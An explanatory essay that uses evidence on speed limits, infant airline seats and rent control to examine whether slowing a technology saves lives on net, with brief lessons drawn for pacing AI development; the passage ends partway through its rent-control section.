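# Does regulation that slows a technology save lives on net? Lessons from speed limits, rent control and drug policy for AI pacing

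## What does it mean for a rule to save lives on net?

Governments cap the speed of cars, test medicines before sale and ban some drugs outright in order to prevent deaths. Such rules can also cause deaths, often far from the harm they target. A rule saves lives on net if it prevents more deaths than it causes, directly or indirectly, compared with what would have happened without it. The same test applies to AI pacing, the proposal to deliberately control when developers build AI systems above a given level of capability, but almost all the figures in that comparison are forecasts.

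Child seats on aeroplanes are a good first example because there are estimates of both the deaths a rule would prevent and the deaths it would cause. American airlines let a child under two fly free on a parent's lap. An infant is safer in a safety seat, but the seat needs its own ticket. *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011), by the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air-safety regulator, estimates the effect of requiring safety seats. Fares for the average party would rise by 45 percent, and about 14 percent of the families would drive instead. They would add 6.4 billion vehicle-miles over ten years, which at 11.3 deaths per billion miles means 72 deaths. The seats would save perhaps one infant in the same decade.

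The 14 percent is an assumption, and the US National Transportation Safety Board had objected that an earlier version of the FAA's analysis overestimated how many families would drive instead. *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children* (Newman, Johnston and Grossman, 2003) estimates that the rule would do more harm than good if more than about 5 to 10 percent of families switched to driving. The seats would prevent only 0.4 deaths a year, so very little extra driving would cancel the benefit. If 14 percent switched, both analyses imply a net loss of life, somewhat under one life a year using the paper's base figures and about seven using the FAA's.

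### The entries in the ledger

A rule's *direct effect* is the change in the harm it is meant to reduce, before counting side effects. For the infant seat, the direct effect is saving the infant. A fence around a swimming pool has a direct effect if fewer toddlers drown in that pool.

The families who drive are an example of *substitution*, a shift from the restricted thing to something the rule does not cover. Another example is pupils buying soda at the shop across the road after their school removes its soda machine.

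*Offsetting behaviour* means that people take more risk, or move risk elsewhere, because a rule made one activity safer or slower. For example, a cyclist might ride downhill faster after their town makes helmets compulsory. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous with a 1975 study of the first US car-safety regulations, which required seat belts and other devices. Peltzman found more accidents, each less harmful, and no change in the number of drivers killed. Later work has weakened that result. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the protection from the devices appeared to far outweigh it. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls the 1975 study "primitive" and says that critics accept the basic theory but dispute the magnitude. Offsetting is therefore worth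 looking for in any safety rule, but we should not assume that it cancels the whole benefit.

*Delay cost* is the harm people suffer because a beneficial product or discovery arrives later than it would have. If inspections delay a new bridge by two years, villagers spend two more years crossing on a leaky ferry.

Some rules require approval in advance, and whoever grants it can err in two ways. A *false approval* allows something harmful or useless, and a *false rejection* blocks or delays something good. A driving examiner makes a false approval by passing a reckless driver and a false rejection by failing a safe one. If the examiner just gets stricter, false approvals will fall but false rejections will rise, and reducing both requires a better test.

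### Compared with what?

Each count of lives saved or lost is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the rule. Economists call what would have happened the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. Using the year before the rule as a substitute is a tempting shortcut.

In 1955 traffic accidents killed 324 people in Connecticut, a record for the decade. On December 23, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that drivers convicted of speeding would lose their licences for 30 days on a first offence. The next year 284 people died, and Ribicoff claimed that the policy had saved 40 lives. *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) shows that this comparison proves little. Road deaths vary from year to year, and a governor is most likely to crack down after an exceptionally bad year, so the following year would probably have been better anyway.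 Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. Deaths had risen by more than 80 in the year before the crackdown, over twice the saving Ribicoff claimed. A change in record-keeping can also look like a real change. Prussia's recorded suicides jumped 20 percent between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over the counting from local police.

Campbell and Ross then compared Connecticut with four neighbouring states. Deaths per head fell in all five in 1956, and fell further in Rhode Island than in Connecticut, which seems to count against Ribicoff's claim. Over the next three years, however, Rhode Island's rate climbed while Connecticut's kept falling, and a return to normal after one bad year does not explain a gap that keeps widening. Campbell and Ross concluded that the crackdown may have worked but that the evidence did not prove it. They also found that, as a side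 effect, suspensions for driving on an already suspended licence rose from almost none to between 4 and 6 percent of all suspensions, since many people needed their cars and drove regardless.

Comparing neighbours in this way relies on a natural experiment, a real-life situation that sorts people or places into groups roughly as a lottery would. In the standard example, described in the Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in the early 1990s and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food employment on the two sides of the border and found that the increase had not reduced the number of jobs.

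Suppose a county lowers its speed limit and its road deaths fall from 100 to 80, while deaths in the county next door, which changed nothing, fall from 100 to 90. Deaths in the first county would probably have fallen by 10 anyway, so the rule probably prevented the other 10. This calculation is called a "difference in differences", and it works only if deaths in the two counties would otherwise have followed the same trend. It also fails if the rule affects the second county. Ribicoff's crackdown, for example, may have slowed drivers in neighbouring states too, in which case comparing against those states understates its effect.

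When places adopt a rule at different dates, the standard version of the calculation can in theory show harm from a rule that helped everywhere. To check how often this matters, Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, redid estimates from 116 economics papers with newer methods. The sign changed in 12 to 15 percent of comparisons. Much of that is noise, and Hull puts the chance of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at 0.7 to 2.4 percent. So one study is weak evidence of whether a rule helps or harms, but the method as a whole is reasonably reliable.

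The method needs a place without the rule for comparison, and no statistical correction can remove that need. If a rule delays an invention for the whole world, no country has the invention early, so researchers have to forecast the harm from the delay.

### Lives, life-years and money

When governments compare deaths with a rule's other costs in cost-benefit analysis, they often use the *value of a statistical life*, which is the amount a population will pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life. This is not the amount anyone would pay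 to save a particular person from certain death, and the EPA has considered dropping the name because it misleads people on this point. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

A count of lives treats every prevented death as one. A count of *life-years* weighs each death by the years the person would otherwise have lived, so an infant with 75 years ahead counts for far more than someone of 80. Newman and colleagues did the conversion for child seats. If a seat cost $200 per round trip and no family switched to driving, each death prevented would cost about $1.3 billion and each life-year about $43 million. (They counted later years for less than earlier ones, at 3 percent a year, which shrinks the 75 to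 30.)

The choice can reverse the verdict on a rule that protects the young at the expense of the old, or vice versa. It is also politically sensitive. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that set the value for a minor at twice an adult's, then withdrew it in the Federal Register (2026) in favour of one value for all ages. The notice cites the outcry over a 2003 EPA analysis that applied a "senior discount" to people over 65, after which agencies stopped using lower values for older people.

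### An invented example

A hypothetical rule prevents 1,000 deaths a year but drives people to a substitute that kills 300 a year. It also delays by two years an invention that would save 500 people a year. The middle column shows the result over ten years. The right-hand column shows the result if the invention would save 5,000 people a year and nothing else changes.

| Over ten years | Invention saves 500 a year | Invention saves 5,000 a year |
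|---|---:|---:|
| Deaths the rule prevents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Deaths from substitution | −3,000 | −3,000 |
| Deaths from two years' delay | −1,000 | −10,000 |
| Net lives saved | 6,000 | −3,000 |

Changing only the third row, the one anyone would know least about, turns a net saving of 6,000 lives into a net loss of 3,000. Researchers can estimate the first two rows by comparing places that have the rule with places that don't, but the third requires predicting how good an invention will be before it exists. The rule breaks even if the invention would save 3,500 people a year, so anyone who is confident that the rule saves lives on net, or that it loses them, is claiming to know whether the invention would save more or fewer than that.

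The result also depends on how many years are counted. The rule saves a net 700 lives every year, while the lives lost to a two-year delay of the invention are lost only once. Over twenty years, the rule saves a net 14,000 lives before counting the delay, and 4,000 after subtracting the 10,000 lost to it. That holds only if the rule stays as useful as it was at the start and the delay stays at two years, and a rule that delays one invention may well delay the next.

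### The victims nobody can name

The FAA's review lists the three infants whom a child seat would have saved since 1980, by crash: Denver in 1987, Sioux City in 1989 and Charlotte in 1994. If the agency had required seats, no one could have listed the 72 people who would have died on the highways as a result, because their crashes would have looked like any others.

Victims of delay are even harder to find, since they die of whatever the missing product would have treated. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who thinks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is far too cautious, writes in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that they lie in an "invisible graveyard". A regulator who approves a bad drug will read about its victims in the newspaper, but will probably hear nothing about the victims of holding back a good one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* adds that false approvals tend to correct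 themselves and false rejections do not. This is because patients take the bad drug and doctors notice the harm, whereas a drug that nobody may take produces no evidence that it works.

This is a good reason to expect regulators to undercount deaths from delay, but it is not evidence that those deaths are numerous. Deaths that are hard to see are as easy to exaggerate as to ignore. The remedy is to estimate the harm from both errors. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) tries to do this for drug trials, using data on the burden of each disease to weigh one error against the other.

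### Four different kinds of rule

Speed limits, rent control, medicine approval and drug prohibition restrict different kinds of things. A speed limit slows the use of a technology that people already own, and a state can change the limit, count the deaths and change it back. Medicine approval slows new products on their way to market, so the harm from delay and false rejections weighs heavily in its net effect on lives. Drug prohibition restricts a market in things that already exist and that some people badly want, so substitution is the effect to watch.

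Kenworthy (2025), in *Regulatory policy*, separates economic regulation, which governs matters such as prices and entry into a market, from social regulation, which aims at safety, health and the environment. Rent control caps a price, so it is economic regulation, and it does not slow a technology. Researchers seldom measure its effects in lives; they study rents, who stays in their home and how much housing owners supply. Rent control can show how people respond to a limit, but it cannot provide a death toll to compare with those for speed limits and drug policy.

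## Did lower speed limits save lives once every road is counted?

Congress introduced a national speed limit of 55 mph to save fuel during the oil embargo, through the Emergency Highway Energy Conservation Act of 1974. Most states had allowed 70 or 75 mph, and all of them complied within three months. In April 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates, the long-distance motorways outside cities, and 38 states did so by the end of the year. Congress repealed the national limit in December 1995.

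Road deaths fell sharply in 1974, and saving lives soon became a second justification for the limit. *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities* (Farmer, 2019) cites a National Research Council committee's estimate that the limit prevented 3,000 to 5,000 deaths that year and was still preventing 2,000 to 4,000 in 1983. These figures are hard to check because every state adopted the limit at once, which left none to compare with, and because people were driving less anyway due to the oil crisis and the recession that followed.

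The 1987 relaxation is more informative because some states kept the 55 mph limit. Early studies, which Farmer also reviews, mostly found that deaths or fatal crashes on rural interstates rose by 15 to 22 percent where the limit went up.

### The argument that 65 was safer

In *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, Lave and Elias (1994) objected that such studies covered only the roads whose limit had changed. Across whole states, they found that the 65 mph limit had reduced the fatality rate by 3.4 to 5.1 percent. If so, by the mid-1980s the 55 mph limit was causing more deaths than it prevented.

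They had two explanations, the first of which was about how police spent their time. States had to keep the proportion of speeding drivers low or lose federal highway money, and an hour of patrolling controls more speeders on an interstate than on any other road. Charles Lave reports in Access Magazine that by 1983 rural interstates took up 29 percent of patrol hours but had only 9 percent of road deaths. That left fewer hours for work such as drunk-driving checkpoints and truck inspections. Once the limit rose, police chiefs could send officers back to that work.

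The second explanation was that drivers would switch to safer roads. Interstates are the safest American roads, and the side roads parallel to them are generally the most dangerous. Some drivers had moved to the side roads because they were less likely to be caught speeding there, and a 65 mph limit would draw them back to the interstates. Lave found that in states with the new limit, traffic on rural interstates grew 1.73 times as fast as traffic overall.

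That ratio amounts to a small difference in growth. If all traffic grew by 4 percent, for example, interstate traffic would have grown by about 7 percent. Some of the extra traffic could be new trips rather than trips moved from side roads.

The timing of the fall in deaths also weakens Lave's case. In the states that raised their limits, the fatality rate fell by 4.68 percent in 1987 and 1.55 percent in 1988. In the states that kept 55 mph, it hardly changed in 1987 and fell by 2.55 percent in 1988. So the whole advantage appeared in 1987, when the new limit applied for nine months at most, and part of it disappeared in the first full year. Lave also ran a state-by-state model that allowed for unemployment, seat-belt laws and other factors, which gave a similar reduction of 3.43 percent.

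Rural interstates also had too few deaths to change the statewide total much. They had about 9 percent of all road deaths, so if deaths on them rose by a third, the total would rise by only 3 percent, which is easy to miss among the ordinary ups and downs. (Lund and Rauch made this objection in 1992.) For the total to fall by 3.4 to 5.1 percent despite that rise, deaths on all the other roads would have to fall by about 7 to 9 percent. That is a lot to expect from moving some patrol cars and a small share of the traffic.

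Greenstone (2002), in *A Reexamination of Resource Allocation Responses to the 65‐mph Speed Limit*, found no evidence of either shift. Without them, there is no reason to expect that the other roads became safer, and the fatality rate on rural interstates rose sharply. Van Benthem (2011), in *Do We Need Speed Limits on Freeways?*, later found that traffic moving to the faster roads was only a minor concern in three western states. Lave and Elias were right that a speed limit should be judged by its effect on every road, but the later evidence suggests that the 65 mph limit increased deaths by that standard too.

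### How much time did each death buy?

Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, calculated how much time higher speed limits save. They compared rural interstates in states that adopted a 65 mph limit with those in states that did not, before and after the change. The fatality rate rose by roughly 35 percent. Speeds rose by only about 2 mph (2.5 mph in the version published in 2004), although the law allowed an increase of 10 mph.

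In the 21 states that raised their speed limits and had complete data, travellers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars. Ashenfelter and Greenstone reason that a state that raised its limit must have valued a life at no more than this, or it would have kept the lower limit. Prices have roughly doubled since then, so the figure is about $3 million in today's dollars, far below the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation now uses as the value of a statistical life.

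The reasoning assumes that state governments knew the tradeoff they were making. In 1987 they could not have known that the fatality rate would rise by 35 percent, so the figure is better evidence of the harm the higher limit did than of how much anyone valued a life.

We can also compare the time saved with the years of life lost, without using money. The 125,000 hours saved per death are about 14 years, or 21 years of waking time at 16 hours a day. Someone killed at 40 loses perhaps 35 to 40 years. On these figures, the higher limit took more years of life than it saved in travel time, unless the typical victim was over about 60. An hour saved on the road is also worth less than an hour of life, because the driver would have been alive for that hour either way.

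This conclusion depends heavily on the 35 percent estimate, which is surprisingly high for such a small change in speed. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so going 2.5 mph faster on an interstate adds less than 10 percent. The fastest drivers may have sped up by more than the average, or the estimate may be too high. In an early study included in Farmer's review, Baum, Wells and Lund estimated the increase at 19 percent. If that is right, faster travel saved about 230,000 hours, or 39 years of waking time, for each additional death. Counting only hours, the time saved was close to the time lost.

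### Costs beyond the road

Besides travel time and deaths, Van Benthem counted the effects of faster driving on non-fatal injuries, car damage, fuel use, climate damage and air pollution. He studied speed limit increases in California, Oregon and Washington in 1987 and 1996. He compared the affected highways with similar ones in the same state, which avoids comparing states as different as Iowa and New Jersey.

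Raising the limit by 10 mph increased actual speeds by 3 to 4 mph, accidents by 9 to 15 percent and fatal accidents by 34 to 60 percent. Near the affected freeways, carbon monoxide rose by 14 to 25 percent and nitrogen oxides by 9 to 16 percent. Fetal deaths in the last three months of pregnancy rose by 9 percent, or 0.07 percentage points. Van Benthem estimates that the costs were three to ten times the benefits, and that the health damage from pollution cost about as much as the road deaths.

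The fetal-death result calls for some caution because it rests on records from California alone, and the matching estimate for infant deaths was too small to distinguish from zero. It is still plausible. Currie and Walker (2011), cited by van Benthem, found that premature births near toll plazas in New Jersey and Pennsylvania fell by about 11 percent after electronic payment reduced the queues. The effect may be smaller today because cars have become much cleaner.

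Van Benthem finds that if people value their travel time at slightly less than the average after-tax wage, the higher limit's costs exceed its benefits even without counting road deaths or deaths from pollution, including those of unborn children.

He also explains why a limit can be worth having even when so many drivers dislike it. Considering only their own time, fuel and safety, drivers gain from going faster if they value a statistical life at $6 million or less, which is within the usual range. Society as a whole gains only if that value is below $0.9 million. Many drivers who want a higher limit are therefore right about their own interests, but much of the harm falls on other people.

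### The long count after repeal

After Congress repealed the national speed limit, states raised their limits to 70 and 75 mph, and eventually to 85 mph on one Texas toll road. Farmer, of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), estimated that higher maximum limits caused 36,760 additional deaths between 1993 and 2017, or 3.8 percent of all US road deaths in that period.

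Farmer modeled the relationship between each state's yearly deaths per mile and its maximum speed limit, controlling for a general trend, unemployment, the share of young drivers and seat-belt use. Each 5 mph increase in the maximum was associated with 8.5 percent more deaths per mile on interstates and freeways and 2.8 percent more on other roads. Farmer then used the model to estimate how many people would have died if every state had kept its 1993 maximum.

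The total is not as precise as it looks. About 23,000 of the 36,760 deaths were on roads other than interstates and freeways, and most of these roads never had the state's maximum limit. The maximum could still have affected them, because many states raised other limits at around the same time, and drivers who get used to 75 mph may also drive faster on smaller roads. But states that raised their limits may also have differed in road improvements, safety campaigns or driving laws, none of which the model includes. At the low end of the margin of error, the effect on other roads would be about a third of the main estimate.

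The interstate figure of 13,638 deaths is easier to believe, because limits rose most directly on interstates and other studies find similar increases there. Friedman, Hedeker and Richter separately attributed 12,545 deaths on all roads between 1995 and 2005 to higher limits. Farmer's yearly figures for the same period add up to about 15,700. The two estimates are close enough to suggest that the toll was well over ten thousand, though they may share some flaws.

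Farmer's results also count against Lave and Elias. If higher limits made the other roads safer, deaths there should have fallen in the states that raised their limits most, but Farmer found the opposite in the model.

### Wales goes down to 20

Most of the American evidence comes from raising speed limits, but Wales lowered one. On 17 September 2023 it cut the default limit on restricted roads, which are mostly residential or busy pedestrian streets, from 30 mph to 20 mph. *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* (Browning, 2026) reports that the length of road with a 20 mph limit rose from about 870 km to 13,000 km. Nearly all of that length previously had a 30 mph limit, so statisticians count 20 mph and 30 mph roads together to compare the same streets before and after.

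These roads had 378 casualties between April and June 2026, down from 584 in the same months of 2023. The Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* presents this 35 percent drop as further evidence that the limit is working, but the quarter was unusually good. Welsh Government statistics show 1,469 collisions on these roads in 2025 as a whole, 22 percent fewer than in 2022 but 2 percent more than in 2024.

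Collisions on such roads had been declining for a decade, so some of the fall would have happened anyway. *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026), from the Welsh Parliament's research service, Senedd Research, compares Wales with its neighbours, which had no national change in speed limits. Averaged over a year to smooth out the seasons, casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads changed as follows between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024.

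| | 20 and 30 mph roads | Other roads |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wales | −23.8% | +4.4% |
| England | −5.2% | −3.1% |
| Scotland | +3.1% | −6.4% |

With England as the comparison, the new limit in Wales seems to have reduced casualties on these roads by nearly a fifth. It is hard to see what else would have made Welsh streets so much safer while casualties on English and Scottish streets changed little.

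But the right-hand column shows that casualties on faster roads rose in Wales while they fell in England and Scotland. In 2025, Wales had 417 fewer collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads than in 2022, but the totals imply roughly 120 more on all other roads, which leaves a net reduction of about 300.

Some drivers may have switched to faster routes to avoid the 20 mph zones, the kind of substitution Lave described. Or there may have been more traffic overall, which reached a record level in Wales in 2025. Nobody can yet tell, because there are no official figures for how much traffic uses roads with each speed limit. OSR, the UK's statistics regulator, cites this gap as a reason to be sceptical of very confident claims about the limit's effects. But even if the limit caused all the extra collisions, it would still have reduced the total.

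Across all Welsh roads, 96 people died in 2022, 84 in 2024 and 91 in 2025. These numbers are too small to reveal much, and they show a fall since 2022 but a rise since 2024. Serious injuries are more numerous, but one Welsh police force switched in May 2023, and another in November 2025, to a method that records more injuries as serious. After adjusting for the first change, Senedd Research found that the number of people killed or seriously injured on 20 and 30 mph roads had fallen by 17.4 percent by the end of 2024. The Welsh limit has therefore very probably prevented injuries, and probably some deaths, but no one can say how many.

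The delay is small and spread across many drivers. Transport for Wales, in *Default 20mph speed limit on restricted roads* (2025), found that average speeds on main through roads fell from 28.7 to 24.9 mph after the change. That adds about 19 seconds to each mile. Of 60 average journey times, 57 got longer, 44 of them by no more than two minutes. Drivers also benefit. Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers* (2026) reports about 400 fewer drivers and passengers killed or injured on these roads in 2024–25 than in 2022–23.

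Many people still hated the 20mph limit. A petition to scrap the law attracted a record 470,000 signatures, according to Highways News' *20mph*. Labour politician Alun Davies writes in *20mph and all that* (2026) that commentators routinely give the limit as one reason Labour lost the Welsh election of May 2026.

The 20 mph limit has outlasted the government that introduced it. Groves (2026) reports in *Senedd rejects Reform bid to scrap 20mph speed limits* that the Welsh Parliament voted 51 to 37 to keep it after the right-wing party Reform moved to abolish it. Limits on individual roads can still change. In July 2024 the government issued guidance to help local authorities review their 20 and 30 mph limits, and in February 2026 Skates (2026), then the transport secretary, proposed changing some of these limits on trunk roads.

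The official evaluation will take much longer than the political process did. The Welsh Government's *Request for information* (2026), a reply to a member of the public, lists a process report due in the second quarter of 2026, a mid-term evaluation in the second quarter of 2027 and the final analysis of the limit's impact in 2029.

### Why speed limits are a favourable case for regulation

A speed limit works almost as soon as the signs change, and the harm it targets is easy to count. The US government keeps a census of fatal crashes, so a state that makes a mistake can find out within a few years. It can also undo the mistake easily. In 1987 most states changed their limits within nine months, and a Welsh council can return a single street to 30 mph.

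A lower speed limit also takes only a few minutes from each traveller, though it affects a great many people. Delaying a medicine can leave patients without treatment, but slower traffic rarely does comparable harm. A lower limit can therefore do more good than harm even if it prevents only a modest number of deaths.

AI pacing would have few of these advantages. Its supporters want to prevent harms that include catastrophes for which there is no yearly count, and a delay could hold back inventions that save lives. The success of speed limits is therefore weak evidence that slowing AI would save lives. Lave's question about where the traffic goes also applies to AI, because less careful developers elsewhere might replace those who are slowed. Economists didn't produce a good answer for American roads until 2002, even though every death was recorded and some states had kept the 55 mph limit,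 which allowed a comparison.

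## Whom did rent control help, and what did it do to housing supply?

Economists have followed tenants and buildings for many years after rent control rules changed. Their work shows who gained, who lost and how long the harms took to appear, although rent control does not slow a technology.

### What a cap does

Suppose a flat would rent for $2,000 a month on the open market and a new law holds the rent at $1,500. The sitting tenant saves $500 a month but loses that saving by moving out, so some tenants stay in homes that no longer suit them. Kholodilin (2024), in *Rent Control*, gives the example of a widow who keeps a large flat long after her family has left, while bigger households search for one that size.

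At first, rent control only reduces the landlord's income, because taking a building off the rental market takes time. Over the years, though, selling becomes more attractive than letting, because someone who wants to live in the flat will pay what it is worth as a home, whatever the legal rent. Owners who keep letting can skimp on repairs, since few tenants who save $500 a month on rent will move out over a dripping tap. Developers can build in cities without rent control. When rental flats are sold or never built, later tenants compete for fewer homes and bid up the rents that the law does not cover.

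The strength of these effects depends on the type of cap. During the Second World War the US government imposed hard controls, which set the rent. The laws of the 1970s, often called rent stabilisation, limited only how fast rents could rise. *The Redistribution of Housing Wealth Caused by Rent Control* (Ahern and Giacoletti, 2024) explains that these laws usually tied increases to inflation, exempted new buildings and let landlords return to the market rent when a tenant left. Inflation makes letting less profitable every year under a hard freeze, whereas under stabilisation the rent starts at the market level with each new tenancy and falls behind only gradually.

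Letting the rent reset between tenants gives the landlord a reason to want long-standing tenants to leave, because the landlord profits when they do. Without a reset, that reason disappears, but the rent may stay below the market level permanently.

### San Francisco extends its cap

In 1979 San Francisco capped rent increases in existing buildings. It exempted future buildings to avoid discouraging construction. It also exempted owner-occupied buildings with four flats or fewer, because their "mom and pop" landlords seemed less driven by profit. In November 1994 voters narrowly removed the exemption for small buildings built before 1980. A tenant in a three-flat house from 1978 then had a cap on rent increases that a tenant in a similar house from 1982 lacked.

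*The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2018) used this arbitrary cutoff in building age as a natural experiment. It compared tenants of small buildings built in 1900–1979 with tenants of those built in 1980–1990 in the same zip code, using address records that tracked people after they moved. Before 1994 the two groups had moved at similar rates. The results held when the older group included only buildings from 1960–1979, which are more like the newer ones.

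| Period | Uncapped tenants still at their old address | Extra share of capped tenants still there | Extra share still in San Francisco |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1994–1999 | 54.1% | +2.2 points | +2.0 points |
| 2000–2004 | 18.3% | +3.5 points | +4.5 points |
| 2005 onwards | 11.4% | +1.5 points | +3.7 points |

The cap kept only a few tenants in every hundred from moving, but most of those would otherwise have left the city, which is the displacement rent control is meant to prevent. Tenants who would have stayed anyway also gained, because they paid less rent. The cap raised the share of tenants who stayed in San Francisco by 2.8 percentage points among white tenants and about 10 points among Black and Hispanic tenants, although the sample of Black tenants was small and the researchers had to infer race from names and addresses.

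Landlords responded more strongly than tenants. By the late 2000s the number of renters in the newly capped buildings had fallen by about 15 percent relative to the comparison buildings. Capped buildings were 8 percentage points more likely to become condominiums or a similar form of shared ownership. Other owners demolished their buildings and built new ones, which were exempt from the cap. The number of renters living under the cap fell by 25 percent.

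Most of the homes that left the rental market were still occupied. The number of owner-occupiers rose by an amount equal to 8 percent of the buildings' original residents, while the total number of residents fell by about 6 percent, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Small buildings held about 44 percent of the city's rental homes, so a 15 percent loss of rentals in those buildings reduced the citywide rental stock by about 6 percent. The effect on renters was probably smaller, because some buyers of converted flats would otherwise have rented.

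In the areas where prices rose fastest, the cap made tenants over 40 who had lived at their address for less than four years less likely to stay than similar tenants without a cap. Diamond and colleagues infer that landlords worked to remove them. Owners could legally evict tenants by moving in or by taking the flats off the rental market, or could pay them to leave.

### How much did later tenants pay?

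Comparing buildings cannot show what happened to rents across the city, because if fewer rentals pushed up rents everywhere, tenants in the newer buildings paid more too. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Diamond and colleagues therefore used a model of how people choose neighbourhoods to estimate that the 1994 law raised rents citywide by 5.1 percent. In the later version of their paper, they say only that rents "likely" rose.

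In the model, covered tenants gained $2.9 billion from rent control, and higher rents cost tenants the same amount. Tenants who lived in the city in 1994 bore 58 percent of that cost, so they came out about $1.2 billion ahead. Those who arrived later bore the other 42 percent and lost about $1.2 billion. Diamond told CityLab (2018) that this was "somewhat of a transfer from future tenants to incumbent tenants."

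The exact tie depends on the model, and a slightly different estimate of the rent increase would turn it into a net gain or loss for tenants. The direction of the transfer is more certain, because rental homes did disappear and anyone who moved to San Francisco after 1994 had to choose from those that were left.

The cap may also have raised the city's average income, contrary to its purpose. By 2015, residents of the capped buildings came from neighbourhoods with incomes 2.8 percent higher than those the comparison group came from. Only about 15 percent of the capped housing had been converted or rebuilt, so if newcomers to that housing accounted for the whole difference, their incomes were about 18 percent higher. This evidence is indirect because it uses the average income of people's old neighbourhoods, not their own incomes.

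### St. Paul tries a strict cap

In November 2021, voters in St. Paul, Minnesota, approved a rent cap by 53 percent to 47. Unlike San Francisco's law, it had almost none of the usual exemptions. It limited rent increases to 3 percent a year regardless of inflation, even when a new tenant moved in, and it applied to buildings not yet built.

Ahern and Giacoletti compared nearly 170,000 property sales in and around St. Paul. In the nine months after the city adopted rent control, property values there fell by 4.4 to 5.8 percent relative to the surrounding area, and apartment buildings with at least eight units lost more than 13 percent. Part of this loss was a transfer from landlords to tenants, who could expect to pay less rent. But owner-occupied homes also lost value, and because there are so many of them, their owners bore the largest share of the total loss. Autor, Palmer and Pathak found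 that when Cambridge, Massachusetts, ended rent control in the 1990s, values rose even for properties that had never been controlled.

The cap was also poorly targeted. Renters with incomes under $22,500 gained an estimated $2,667, while those with incomes above $90,000 gained $15,563, because rents in richer areas would have risen faster without the cap. The estimates are based on the assumption that tenants gain exactly what landlords lose, so they may leave out some of the value poorer tenants place on security.

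The city began to loosen the cap before it took effect. In April 2022 it issued rules that let landlords approve their own increases of up to 8 percent in some circumstances. In January 2023 it exempted new buildings for 20 years and allowed larger increases after some tenants left. In 2025 the council made the exemption permanent for housing built in 2005 or later, The Minnesota Star Tribune reported.

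Construction still fell sharply. Saint Paul issued permits for more than 2,000 homes in each of 2020 and 2021, about 1,200 in each of 2022 and 2023, 404 in 2024 and 357 in 2025, according to *Housing policies in Saint Paul yield mixed results, data and developers say* (Hembre, Starling and Xu, 2026). Developers interviewed for the paper blamed the cap, mainly for scaring off investors.

The timing only partly fits that story. The 2022 total was about half the previous year's but still among the city's ten highest in five decades. The steepest fall came in 2024, a year after new buildings had become exempt. Interest rates were high, and developers have reason to blame a rule they dislike. Hembre and colleagues acknowledge that they have no hard data on the cause. But investors who had seen the rules change so often had little reason to trust a 20-year exemption. At Highland Bridge, a redevelopment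 of an old Ford plant, the builders of a large apartment block stopped work for several years after the vote. Construction there resumed after the exemption became permanent.

Despite the lack of building, typical rents in St. Paul fell by 10 percent after inflation between October 2020 and March 2026. The decline began a year before the vote, so the cap can't explain all of it, and the many homes permitted in 2019–2021 probably helped. The shortage of new homes could still raise rents later.

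### How typical are these cities?

Kholodilin found 206 works on the effects of rent control, published or circulated since 1967. In his summary for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, he counts the results as follows.

| Outcome | Studies | Fell | No effect | Rose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rents in controlled homes | 65 | 56 | 6 | 3 |
| Rents in uncontrolled homes | 17 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
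| Housing supply | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| New construction | 16 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Housing quality | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Residents' mobility | 26 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Mismatch of homes and households | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Home ownership | 22 | 5 | 4 | 13 |

A count like this weights weak and strong studies equally and doesn't measure the size of an effect. It also combines studies of wartime freezes with studies of mild stabilisation. Still, the agreement is hard to dismiss, and it holds when Kholodilin counts only published studies. The results for construction are among the least uniform, perhaps because so many laws exempt new buildings.

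The mobility row can be read as showing a harm or a benefit. Kholodilin lists lower mobility among the harms, because people who cannot afford to move may turn down better jobs or live in the wrong-sized home. But rent control is also meant to help tenants stay in their homes. In San Francisco, most of the tenants who stayed at their address because of the cap would otherwise have left the city, which supports the more favourable reading.

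### The case for the defence

PolicyLink's *Economists Are Rethinking Rent Control* argues that the standard objection to rent control rests on "toy models" rather than evidence of widespread harm. That complaint was fairer before economists had studies like the one from San Francisco. The Urban Institute (2019), a Washington think tank, argues more carefully that modern laws usually include features that limit the harm to supply, and that economists often leave out benefits such as stable neighbourhoods and protection from eviction.

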